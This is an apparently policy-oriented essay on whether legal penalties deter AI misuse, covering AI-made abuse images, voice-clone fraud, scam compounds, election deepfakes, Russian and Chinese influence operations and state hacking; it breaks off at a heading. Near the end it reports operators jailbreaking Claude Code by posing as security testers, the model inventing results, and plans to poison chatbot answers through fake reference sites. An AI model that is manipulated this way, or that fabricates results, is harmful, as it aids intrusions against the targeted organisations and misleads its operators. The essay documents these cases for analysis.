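People who trade child abuse images already face some of the longest sentences for any misuse of AI. Austin Pittman, a 35-year-old from Ohio, received 14 years in prison after admitting he distributed real abuse images and used AI to make new ones from pictures of children he had access to. The US Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* traces the case to several tips about his account on the messaging app Kik.

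Pittman used an ordinary messaging app, and the man in Utah kept his images on his phone. Convictions like theirs mostly show what happens to careless offenders. A trader who uses Tor and runs a model on his own computer knows the act is a serious crime and has taken steps to avoid the penalty. Adding years to a 14-year sentence is unlikely to deter him, for the same reason that California's three-strikes law had so little effect.

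American law may also leave a gap. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court panel held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers possessing AI-generated abuse images at home if they show no real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing them. Where the ruling applies, someone who only possesses these images at home faces no penalty for it, even if the police could easily find him.

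Warnings can still steer some people in this group towards help, even on Tor. Traders are more vulnerable than private users because they have to trust strangers. Undercover accounts on trading forums could make them doubt those strangers, much as the National Crime Agency's fake DDoS-for-hire sites were meant to unsettle customers. For traders who already expect a long sentence if caught, making arrest seem more likely is the only way left to strengthen the threat.

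## Can penalties deter fraudsters who use AI?

Of all misusers, fraudsters most resemble the person in Becker's model. They want money, they know that fraud is a crime, and most would presumably stop if the expected penalty outweighed the profit. North Korean hackers also steal money, but they do it for a government that protects them. Unlike an abuser fixated on an ex-partner, a fraudster doesn't care who the victim is. A credible threat of punishment should therefore deter fraudsters, but its credibility depends mostly on where they live.

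### A cloned voice in Florida

David Sanchez, 36, lived in Port St. Lucie, Florida, within reach of a federal court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes how he posed as the online streamer N3ON to the organisers of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that sells mostly on jokes and celebrity. He signed agreements in N3ON's name and sent an AI-generated recording that mimicked the streamer's voice. The organisers sent him about $260,000 in cryptocurrency, much of which he converted to dollars and spent on himself. He pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, and in November 2026 a judge sentenced him to 47 months in prison.

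Suppose Sanchez valued a year of freedom at $100,000. His sentence would then be equivalent to losing about $392,000. If he expected to keep the money even after conviction, by Becker's rule he would need to expect a 66 per cent chance of conviction to be deterred (260,000 ÷ 392,000). If he expected a court to take all of it back, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent (260,000 ÷ (260,000 + 392,000)). Expecting to lose his career or reputation would lower it further.

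No realistic estimate of the risk comes close to either figure. Third Way estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of cyber incidents in the United States led to an arrest. If Sanchez had put his chance of conviction at 1 in 100 and expected to keep the money, deterring him would have taken a sentence he considered as bad as losing $26 million. That would be 260 years in prison if he counted each year as a $100,000 loss.

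American law also punished the impersonation without any special rule about AI, so Sanchez would have faced the same penalty for it if he had hired a human impressionist. Aggravated identity theft carries a fixed two-year term, which a judge must add to any other sentence, so it accounts for 24 of the 47 months.

### How much AI adds to the gain

The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its 2025 figures. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million, according to PPC Land. Losses from all online crime reported to the bureau came to $20.877 billion, so complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 4 per cent of the total. They involved about $40,000 each on average, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

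Investment scams made up most of the reported losses to AI-assisted fraud. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts AI-assisted investment scams at $632 million of the $8.6 billion that Americans reported losing to investment scams overall. The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, and victims who don't suspect that a voice is synthetic won't mention AI in their complaints. With only one year of data, we can't yet tell how fast the losses are growing.

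INTERPOL (2026) estimates that fraud using AI is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud. If so, there is a sound economic argument for punishing it more heavily. A 1 in 20 chance of conviction is enough to deter the voice-cloning fraudster if he expects to gain $10,000 from his calls. If AI raised his gain to $45,000, deterring him would take either a chance of more than 1 in 5 or a penalty 4.5 times as heavy.

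The multiplier is doubtful, though. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, a review from the United Nations' crime research institute, finds no systematic evidence of how much AI helps criminals and warns that governments are basing policy on striking individual cases. The most successful gangs may also have been the first to adopt AI, which would make it look more lucrative than it is. In 2025, most of the scammers OpenAI caught were using ChatGPT to do familiar work faster, especially translating and writing messages.

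### Longer sentences for using AI

In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the second most senior official at the US Justice Department, announced that prosecutors could seek longer sentences for criminals who used AI. She compared using AI in a crime to using a gun. As VonCannon (2024) explains in *How Harsher Penalties For AI Crimes May Work In Practice*, American judges start from sentencing guidelines, which they don't have to follow. The guidelines give each crime a number of levels and add more for aggravating facts. They had no entry for AI, but they had one for "sophisticated means", which adds two levels.

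VonCannon, a former federal prosecutor, applies the US federal sentencing guidelines to a fraud in Hong Kong, in which scammers on a video call used deepfakes of a company's finance chief and other staff to obtain more than $25 million. If an American court convicted the ringleader, and he had little or no criminal record, the guidelines would suggest 78 to 97 months in prison. The enhancement for "sophisticated means", applied because of the deepfakes, would raise that to 97 to 121 months.

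The sentence would therefore be about a quarter longer. If fraudsters responded as weakly as offenders did to California's three-strikes law, this would reduce fraud by about 3 per cent. If they responded as strongly as the prisoners released in Italy, fraud would fall by about 18 per cent. Such a strong response is unlikely because few fraudsters have read the sentencing guidelines.

The example also shows how little prison time a large fraud brings for each dollar stolen. Sanchez served a month for every $5,500 he took, whereas the ringleader would get more than $200,000 for each month, even with the extra time for AI. If the ringleader valued a year of freedom at $100,000 and could keep the money, he would commit the fraud even if he were certain to serve ten years. In practice he would have to share the money, and rich people probably value their freedom more. Still, taking the money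 back would matter far more to him than two extra levels.

Congress has considered a more direct approach in H.R. 6306, the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced in the House in November 2025. Lieu's office announced in *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025) that the bill would raise the maximum fines and prison terms. But the bill's maximum prison terms for crimes committed with AI are the same as those already in force.

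| Crime | Longest prison term now | Longest term with AI under H.R. 6306 | Largest standard fine now | Largest standard fine with AI under H.R. 6306 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail or wire fraud | 20 years (30 if it affects a bank) | 20 years | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Bank fraud | 30 years | 30 years | $1 million | $2 million |
| Money laundering | 20 years | 20 years | $500,000, or twice the sum laundered | $1 million, or three times the sum laundered |
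| Impersonating a federal official | 3 years | 3 years | $250,000 | $1 million |

Even the higher fines would often change little, because courts can already fine an offender up to twice what he gained or his victims lost. Someone who steals more than $500,000 by wire fraud can therefore be fined more than $1 million.

Sentences are also far below the existing maximums. Sanchez could have received 20 years for money laundering plus the fixed two for identity theft, but he got 47 months, 18 per cent of that total. Raising the maximum to 30 or 40 years would have made no obvious difference to him, and people give little weight to distant years in prison anyway.

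A longer sentence would not have affected the offenders in the bill's own examples. In May 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in calls to senators, governors and business leaders. Two months later someone imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers. Lieu's office described the people behind such incidents as unidentified.

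The bill has made little progress. In July 2026, Policy Soup's *H.R. 6306 (119th) Political Perspectives* still listed it with the House Judiciary Committee. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). An earlier version, from November 2024, never got past referral to the same committee, according to Congress Docket's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*. The current bill will also lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

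Italian legislators have also proposed heavier penalties for crimes committed with AI. In the draft paper *Robot-Facilitated Crime*, Panattoni (2025) discusses the proposal and compares AI with weapons and accomplices, which many legal systems already treat as reasons for a longer sentence. But Panattoni argues that legislators should decide crime by crime whether to raise the penalty, according to how much harm the technology adds.

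### The best case for a special law

A law against AI fraud might deter people through the publicity it attracts. Rep. Vern Buchanan's office, in *The AI Fraud Accountability Act Makes Clear*, promoted a rival bill in March 2026 by saying that "if you use AI to defraud Americans, you will be prosecuted". The office was right to emphasize the certainty of prosecution. News coverage of a new law would reach many more people than a change to the sentencing guidelines, and might persuade some beginners that the police are paying attention.

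The British adverts against booters seem to have worked by telling teenagers that the attacks were a crime. Most fraudsters already know that fraud is a crime, but similar adverts might still work on someone who thinks of imitating a streamer as a stunt, or who has only just come across a voice-cloning app. Like the fear of breath tests, the adverts' effect would fade if few prosecutions followed.

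A better argument for long sentences is that they give prosecutors leverage. A defendant who faces a long sentence has more reason to plead guilty and give evidence against others in return for a shorter one. In a fraud ring, this could make members more likely to be caught, because each one who talks makes the others easier to catch. It could be especially useful against the people who recruit accomplices, clone voices or launder money, since they know names that the victims don't.

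H.R. 6306 would add little of this leverage, because it leaves maximum prison sentences unchanged. Sanchez pleaded guilty without it, and prosecutors in a case like his can already bargain with the roughly 18 years between the likely sentence and the maximum. To obtain the bill's larger fine, they would also have to prove that the fraudster used AI. A mandatory minimum would change actual sentences more. The White House proposed some mandatory minimums to Congress in October 2026, but these were for fraud against federal benefits programmes, according to *Trump administration presses Congress for anti-fraud legislation* (Talcott, 2026).

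An extra penalty might also persuade some fraudsters to stop using AI, which would make them less productive. But H.R. 6306 covers any fraud committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence", which probably includes using a chatbot to translate a letter as well as cloning a voice. If nearly every scammer uses AI for something, a penalty this broad gives them no reason to avoid the most harmful uses of AI.

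### Who chooses to work in a scam compound

Sanchez worked within reach of the court that sentenced him, but much online fraud comes from scam compounds, many of them in Cambodia and Myanmar. These are guarded complexes where hundreds of people may work in shifts to defraud strangers by phone. Lucente cites an estimate that at least 300,000 people work in the industry, which earns more than $43.8 billion a year in the Mekong region of South-East Asia alone.

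AI companies occasionally learn how scam compounds operate, because the staff use chatbots for office work as well as for fraud. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a centre, very probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to write announcements, manage its accounts and assign desks and dormitory places. Some of its users asked about the criminal penalties for people caught running online scams, so they had at least thought about the risk. They may have been managers weighing that risk, or captives wondering what would happen to them after a raid.

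The Cambodian romance scam that relied on ChatGPT and paid adverts had departments and daily progress reports. Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with Indonesian-speaking workers. Each victim had a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take at the end. A few users OpenAI linked to the scam said they were scam workers, including one who asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

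OpenAI bans accounts used for scams, but large scam centres usually try to start again with small changes. Some Cambodian scammers told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which readers had begun to associate with AI. In Nigeria, people running a fake investment firm asked it how to hide their location and get past the rules on social media adverts. Another Cambodian group used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers who could recover money from earlier scams. A website linked to the group imitated the FBI's complaint centre, and its "file a complaint" button led to a Telegram account run by an impostor. This could earn the scammers more money and also make punishment less likely, because victims may think they have reported the crime when they have only told another scammer.

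The bosses of the scam compounds, most of them Chinese or Taiwanese, decide where to set up and keep most of the profit. They have property and businesses to lose, so they should be among the easiest fraudsters to deter if someone is willing to arrest them. Civil war makes this unlikely in Myanmar. Monitors told DW that the fighting has made it easy for scammers to set up inside fortified compounds there.

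Recruiters also choose to take part, and some advertise openly. An October 2026 Telegram advert offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a "modelling" job in Pakistan with shifts from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. An analyst who studies these adverts said they are typical of recruitment for romance scams, in which attractive women talk to victims on video. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that when the authorities closed many Chinese-language recruitment channels, scam managers began posting their own CVs, listing the languages they spoke and the size of the teams they had run.

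Le reports that a growing share of workers apply voluntarily, some out of desperation and some for the pay. Penalties might deter those who have other ways to earn a living. But many others answered adverts for ordinary jobs and then found they couldn't leave. Penalties can't deter them, because a worker who refuses to send messages may be beaten that night, which outweighs any sentence a court might impose years later.

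Punishing workers who were trafficked into scam compounds can make their bosses safer. The Cambodian government generally treats people found in the compounds as offenders, according to Li Ling, who investigates trafficking for the nonprofit Eos Collective, in the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's report on stranded workers after Cambodia's crackdown* (2026). The government says it screens everyone to separate victims from perpetrators. Survivors often return home with debts and a fear of prosecution, according to UN News (2026), and that fear makes them less likely to tell the police who ran the compound. Some Ugandans who went home in debt later took scam work in Madagascar, attracted by large joining bonuses.

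### Did the crackdowns reduce fraud?

Cambodia's recent crackdown is a large test of what happens when a government turns against scam compounds it had long tolerated. In late 2025 the United States indicted Chen Zhi, founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, over a huge cryptocurrency scam. Cambodia arrested and extradited him in 2026, and in March its parliament passed a law that allows life sentences for running online scams. The government says that between July 2025 and August 2026 it raided 624 sites, detained nearly 30,000 suspects and jailed 3,477 of them to await trial. It then announced that no large scam compounds remained, as ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) reports.

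Some compounds did close. Blue Dragon, a Vietnamese charity that helps trafficked people, said calls for help had fallen drastically. Tens of thousands of workers left, and by June China had brought home more than 20,000 people linked to scam centres.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Amnesty International counted 86 scam compounds in Cambodia in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) adds that the government had intervened at only 24 of the 86. The count may have risen partly because gangs were splitting into smaller sites, and it predates the last four months of raids. But adverts for scam work in Cambodia continued into the autumn.

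The raids also mostly caught the people with the least choice. Mark Taylor, who used to work on trafficking in Cambodia for the US aid agency, told Le that the government had arrested forced labourers while avoiding nearly all the owners and managers. Chen is an important exception. In October, Cambodia said it had seized $1 billion in assets from one alleged network and asked Interpol to help find 29 ringleaders. Critics quoted by Associated Press want action against the politicians and business families they say protected the industry.

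Many bosses moved to other countries. In the first months of 2026, Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners over alleged cybercrime. Researchers and officials there blamed gangs that were leaving Cambodia and Myanmar for Sri Lanka's easier visas and weaker enforcement. Scoop's *ASEAN, China, And UNODC Agree To A Plan Of Action* records that a UN official had described partial displacement after raids in the Philippines in 2023. Lucente likewise describes the first half of 2026 as "displacement, not disruption".

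Loss estimates don't settle whether penalties deter fraudsters who use AI. JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech* (2024) reports a United Nations estimate that scams cost victims in East and South-East Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. The UN's estimate for 2025 was $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion. RTHK's *Online scam losses at least tripled to US$114b in 2025* (2026) describes the increase as at least threefold, which matches the rise in the upper estimate. Part of the increase comes from adding Australia and New Zealand to the later figure. The 2025 estimate covers only the first half-year of Cambodia's crackdown, so it can't show what the raids and extraditions of 2026 achieved.

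Starting again costs little enough to explain why the gangs keep moving. The Vietnamese investigator Ngo Minh Hieu told Le that a 15-person scam operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000 to set up, using second-hand phones and computers, and databases, scripts and money laundering services sold on Telegram. In October 2026, police in the Vietnamese province of Thanh Hoa charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese person over a scam that had run from a rented hotel since June. The police put the takings at nearly $2 million, or about $22,000 for each person charged, while the setup would have cost less than $270 per person at Hieu's prices.

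The Thanh Hoa group brought its equipment and data from Cambodia, and it avoided hiring Vietnamese staff or targeting Vietnamese victims. The police believe this was to escape detection and arrest. The group evidently weighed the risk of punishment, but it responded by choosing victims in Japan, China, Taiwan, the United States, India and South Korea, whose police would find it harder to reach a hotel in Vietnam.

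## Can penalties deter propagandists?

The scammers in the Thanh Hoa hotel knew that fraud was a crime in every country they called. Propagandists often don't have to worry about breaking the law, because publishing a misleading opinion is legal in most democracies, whether a person or a language model writes it. The law punishes only some of their methods, such as impersonating a candidate or hiding who paid for a message.

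How much the threat of penalties deters propagandists also depends on who they are. Political operatives usually live in the country whose voters they want to influence. Contractors run campaigns for a client, often a foreign government. Believers spread material without pay because they agree with it.

| Test | Domestic operative | Foreign contractor | Unpaid believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the penalty | Usually, but may think the law doesn't apply | Yes | Often none |
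| Expectation of identification | Varies | High, and sometimes welcome | High, if posting under a real name |
| Within reach of the court | Yes | No | Usually |
| Something to lose | Clients, career and liberty | Little, while the client keeps paying | A job and savings, but the cause may matter more |

### The Biden robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a phone call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. The voice told them to save their vote for November, as if voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in the general election.

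Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, had written the script. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, describes his method. He paid a street magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software, and a calling company then placed 9,581 calls. Kramer had the company display the phone number of a prominent local Democrat, whom he had found in public campaign finance records. Confused strangers called the Democrat all evening.

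According to the magician, Kramer said that nobody could trace a call with a false number. But the phone industry has a group that traces illegal calls, and each company that carried these calls named the customer it had received them from. By 7 February, 17 days after the calls, investigators had traced them to Kramer without needing to know which software had made the voice.

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression, each with a maximum of seven years in prison, and 11 of impersonating a candidate, each with a maximum of one. He admitted arranging the robocalls that mimicked Biden, but argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the Democratic Party hadn't approved the primary, making it only a straw poll. Biden also wasn't a declared candidate in the primary, and the message never gave his name. In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on every count,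 as Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*.

The FCC had already fined Kramer $6 million. It counted $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had checked, then doubled the total because of the seriousness of the offence. Kramer says he won't pay. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about phone companies, that such a fine is not binding until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the department has five years from the FCC's order to sue, and that no interest accrues while it waits. It therefore has until late September 2029 to sue Kramer.

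Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, had more success suing Kramer. The acquittal didn't stop them because a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). Federal and state law entitled each voter to $2,500, which the court tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. He never appeared in court, and in November 2025 the judge ordered him to pay $22,500 in total and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refuses to pay this as well.

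The award comes to $2.35 per call. If every call had led to a lawsuit that won the same $7,500, Kramer would owe about $72 million. Private lawsuits can therefore impose a very large penalty, but only if thousands of people sue over a phone message.

Investigators found Kramer within weeks and he confessed, but a jury acquitted him, and he has refused to pay anything. A rare dispute about the status of one primary helped him, so other juries might well convict. He still spent a year awaiting trial with decades in prison possible, and the presidential campaign of Dean Phillips, for which he had worked, distanced itself from him, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Nagin's work suggests that burdens like these can outweigh the formal penalty. A consultant with many clients might see the case and decide against trying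 anything similar.

Kramer testified that he meant the calls as a warning about AI, to provoke regulation. If so, the publicity from a prosecution would only have helped him. Fortune (2024) reported that he said "good luck" when asked about the prospect of jail. But he kept quiet for five weeks, until after the magician had named him, and the magician says Kramer asked for their emails to be deleted. It seems more likely that in January he didn't expect anyone to find him. In that case, publicity about how quickly investigators traced the calls could deter the next operative better than a heavier sentence.

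### Most propaganda is lawful

The damages against Kramer came from laws about how people may make political calls, such as rules on recorded voices and on naming the sender. The FCC fined him for using a false phone number, an offence that doesn't depend on what the caller says. Such penalties are easier to defend in an American court than penalties for spreading false claims.

The First Amendment protects most political speech, including much that is untrue. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal. Governments can still punish fraud and defamation, and can generally punish people who lie to voters about when or how to vote. But an American may publish misleading articles about aid to Ukraine, including large numbers of articles written by a chatbot.

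About 30 US states have passed laws against deceptive AI in elections, according to the campaign group Public Citizen, quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026). Some ban deceptive fakes of candidates close to an election, and others require a label.

Courts can remove such a threat quickly, as happened in California. In September 2024 the governor signed one law restricting deceptive election deepfakes and another requiring large platforms to remove or label them. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advert with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued the same day. Fifteen days later a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked nearly all of the first law, and in August 2025 he struck down both. He found that the deepfake restrictions violated the First Amendment and that the platform requirements conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for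 users' posts.

These laws also frighten some people more than they should. A satirist who publishes under his own name and has assets to lose may drop a legal joke for fear of a vague ban on deceptive content, while a propaganda contractor in Moscow has no reason to worry. Broadening the ban to catch more propaganda would probably deter mostly people like the satirist.

The AI Ads Act, which Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced in July 2026, is narrower. Federal law already forbids some fraudulent misrepresentation in campaigns, and the bill would extend that ban to material made wholly or partly with AI. It would also cover people who falsely claim to act for a candidate or a political committee, and prosecutors would no longer have to show that the misrepresentation was "damaging" to a rival. According to IANS, the bill would write bipartisan recommendations from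 the Federal Election Commission into law. Like the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

A federal rule of this kind might have weakened one of Kramer's defences, since Biden was plainly running for president even though he wasn't on the New Hampshire ballot. But it would do little about campaigns that discuss issues and never impersonate a candidate, and many foreign contractors run campaigns of that kind.

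### Contractors who plan for bans

A private technology company with provincial governments as clients probably ran one of the two Chinese operations that OpenAI described in June 2026. Its staff used ChatGPT through VPNs, posed as Americans and complained on X that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They linked to genuine news stories and asked ChatGPT for comic strips about electricity prices. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, though ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them.

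Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement, and it put the operation in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such campaigns spread. OpenAI depends on data centres and was a target of the second operation, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this kind of campaign. That makes its finding that the posts had no wider effect more believable.

The staff also asked ChatGPT to polish internal reports, which included plans to keep backup accounts and to separate the activity of different accounts so that Facebook wouldn't notice the accounts were working together. They expected bans and treated them as routine. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that they worried about an American court. They had little reason to, since the people who could arrest them worked for the same state as their clients. Losing the contract would probably hurt them more than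 anything a foreign government could do.

### Sanctions and seizures against Doppelganger

The best-documented contractor is the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company whose internal files outsiders have obtained several times. Since 2022 it has run an operation for Russia's Presidential Administration, which researchers call Doppelganger. Its staff copy the website of a real newspaper, plant a slanted or invented story on the copy and use fake social media accounts to send readers there. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) describes designers who make deepfakes and strategists who use AI to find the most sensitive issues in each country.

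In July 2023 the European Union imposed sanctions on seven Russians and five organisations over the operation, according to EU DisinfoLab (2024), a research group. Sanctions typically freeze a target's assets and forbid others to do business with it. Yet *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) traced more than 8,000 political adverts that the agency placed on Facebook in Europe between August 2023 and October 2024. Heise's *Meta makes money with Russian disinformation despite sanctions* reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, earned about $338,000 from them. A ban on doing business with a company has little effect if suppliers don't recognise the company as their customer.

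In September 2024 the US Justice Department used trademark and money laundering law to seize more than 30 web addresses used by Doppelganger. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) found 12 replacement sites, all created within a day of the seizures, and no slowdown in publishing. Booters that returned after police seized their addresses did so about as quickly.

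The operation did have trouble reaching readers. According to Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions*, the links in its posts on X failed for several months, until late November 2024, but the operators kept posting them. Even if the seizures caused the fault, which is unclear, they disrupted the operation for a few months at most.

On the day of the seizures, prosecutors also indicted two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT over a separate scheme that had secretly paid a Tennessee company nearly $10 million to publish political videos. American police could not reach the two employees, but they could reach the company, which closed within days.

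Doppelganger itself kept going, and DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes a network that had operated continuously since 2022. Britain sanctioned the agency in October 2024 and has since sanctioned 66 of its staff, 49 of them in May 2026, according to the UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare*. The government also reports that two other Russian sites, Euromore and Golos, stopped regular work after Britain sanctioned them in December 2025, but by May 2026 it was sanctioning their successors.

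Five months after the latest British sanctions, Doppelganger targeted the American midterms and elections in Israel and France. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) counted more than 50 fake personas and over 1,000 accounts that spread their posts, producing an estimated 150,000 reposts in three days. The cloned news sites behind the posts dated from May 2025, so the operators had kept them in reserve for 17 months. X suspended accounts fast enough that only about 38,000 of the reposts were still visible by 10 October. Its response had improved since CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, found it inconsistent. But the operators had created most of the accounts in a single day and seem to have treated them as disposable.

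Sanctioning individual employees is still a reasonable idea. Some of the people on the project came from the Russian Foreign Ministry or from MGIMO, the university that trains Russia's diplomats, and they may well want to travel or work abroad. When the disinformation historian Thomas Rid studied the agency's files in 2024, it had just over 100 staff, so Britain's list covers a large share of them. Nobody outside the agency has shown whether the sanctions have made it harder to recruit, though enough people stayed to run the October campaign.

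### When exposure is good for business

Rid suggests that publicity may even have helped the agency. In *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), he describes a spreadsheet that listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. A promotional video for the Kremlin opened by boasting of the exposure and of the name Doppelganger, which outsiders had given it. Rid concludes that the agency's most important audience was its client, and that Western alarm helped the agency prove its worth.

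Drawing on more than 3,000 leaked documents, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) found in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* that observers had overestimated the Doppelgänger campaign's impact and that the agency running it had exploited the countermeasures to strengthen its position. Under Becker's rule, sanctions that the agency can show to its client add to the gain from offending as well as to the expected punishment. Sanctions could therefore backfire, since a contractor that profits from notoriety has a reason to be conspicuous.

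However, Rid found the agency's internal claims of success so careless that he wouldn't accept them as proof that it had caused anything. The agency would probably have boasted about something else if nobody had exposed it. Exposure also helps journalists and platforms recognise the next fake, which is a good reason to publish even if the agency enjoys the attention. Governments could at least avoid exaggerating the threat when they announce sanctions.

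### Unpaid believers

In November 2023 a Russian newspaper and a fake American news site published a story claiming that Ukraine's president owned luxury yachts. Within weeks JD Vance, then a senator, asked on a podcast whether Americans should lose their Social Security benefits so that a Ukrainian minister could buy a bigger yacht. Lyndell presents this as one of Doppelganger's successes, but Rid thinks the theme arose in the American debate and the Russians amplified it.

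People who repeat a rumour they believe are not deceiving anyone on purpose, whoever started it. A penalty can't make them doubt the story. Many post under their own names and would be easy to find, but American law generally leaves them alone because they have usually committed no offence.

Other propagandists believe what their fakes show. Suppose a woman uses AI to generate a photograph of officials burning ballots because she is sure it happened. She has a job and lives where a court can reach her, and she may never have thought of the picture as a lie. A notice about election law, shown before the image appears, might stop her, as similar warnings stopped young men from uploading sexual images. Researchers would need to test this, since someone defending a cause may be less easily embarrassed. Prosecuting her could make her a martyr to people who already believe the story.

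### If the campaigns persuade almost nobody

Deterring propagandists may not matter much. Doppelganger has had more failures than successes, according to Lyndell, and Alethea found that individual posts in the October campaign drew little genuine engagement. The three New Hampshire voters who sued Kramer all recognised the call as fake and voted anyway. If foreign propaganda changes few minds, new restrictions on speech would do real harm while preventing little.

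The opposing argument is that AI makes failure cheap. A contractor's decision includes the cost of making and spreading the material, so Becker's rule becomes: run the campaign if

G > p × F + c,

where c is that cost. For a contractor in Moscow or a Chinese provincial city, p × F is close to zero, so c is the main restraint. Suppose a politician repeats one fake story in every thousand. If a person has to write, translate and illustrate each one for $200, every success costs $200,000. If a model does the work for $1, it costs $1,000. (These figures are invented.) A campaign that fails 999 times in a thousand could then still be worth running.

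Even with AI to do the writing, propagandists need accounts that platforms don't remove, web addresses and an audience. The Social Design Agency has AI tools but still employs more than 100 people. Platforms can make these things harder to get in a way that a foreign court can't. But EU DisinfoLab points out that each exposure uses up the limited budgets of the groups that investigate, whereas the operators appear well funded. It judged in 2024 that defenders had been able to "wound but not kill" Doppelganger.

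Counting views may also miss some of the harm. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked plans for Wikipedia-like reference sites designed to influence AI chatbots' answers. Alethea found Doppelganger's fake articles in Google's index and warned that chatbots might cite them. Such an article could reach people through a chatbot's answer even if almost no one read it directly. Neither source measures how often this works.

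False instructions about voting can also do harm without changing anyone's political opinions. Kramer's listeners could think the same of Biden as before and still stay at home on primary day because they misunderstood the rules. Lies of this kind are also the easiest for the law to punish, and Kramer was within reach of US law because he lived in New Orleans.

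## Can states be deterred from misusing AI?

A New Hampshire jury could try Steve Kramer because he lived in the United States. Government hackers and propagandists usually live in a country that won't hand them over, and their job includes acts that a foreign prosecutor would call crimes. As long as the intelligence officer with several hundred fake accounts stays at home, a foreign indictment does little more than rule out holidays abroad and perhaps a later career with an international company.

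To deter someone who misuses AI for a state, other governments have to threaten the state itself. It can lose trade, diplomats, stolen money or the goodwill of other states.

### Two Chinese operations

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, while the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators got past Claude's training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms testing a client's defences. The model sometimes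 invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. These steps are denial rather than punishment, and they make spying more expensive. But AI had already made spying much cheaper by doing work that would otherwise need a team of experienced hackers. AI also leaves prosecutors with fewer people to charge, because a campaign in which people do only a tenth to a fifth of the work needs fewer officers.

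A user linked to Chinese law enforcement described to ChatGPT "cyber special operations" that involved far more people. OpenAI estimates that they used at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user listed more than 100 tactics, such as forging documents, impersonating American officials and harassing dissidents' families. ChatGPT refused to help the user plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister.

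Indictments had already failed to stop this kind of work, though they may have made some officers more careful. In April 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 Chinese police officers over a campaign to silence critics abroad, in which they allegedly used fake accounts and broke into livestreams. Four months later, a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, spread across the Chinese internet. The ChatGPT user claimed that the special operations were behind this.

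### Nye's four routes

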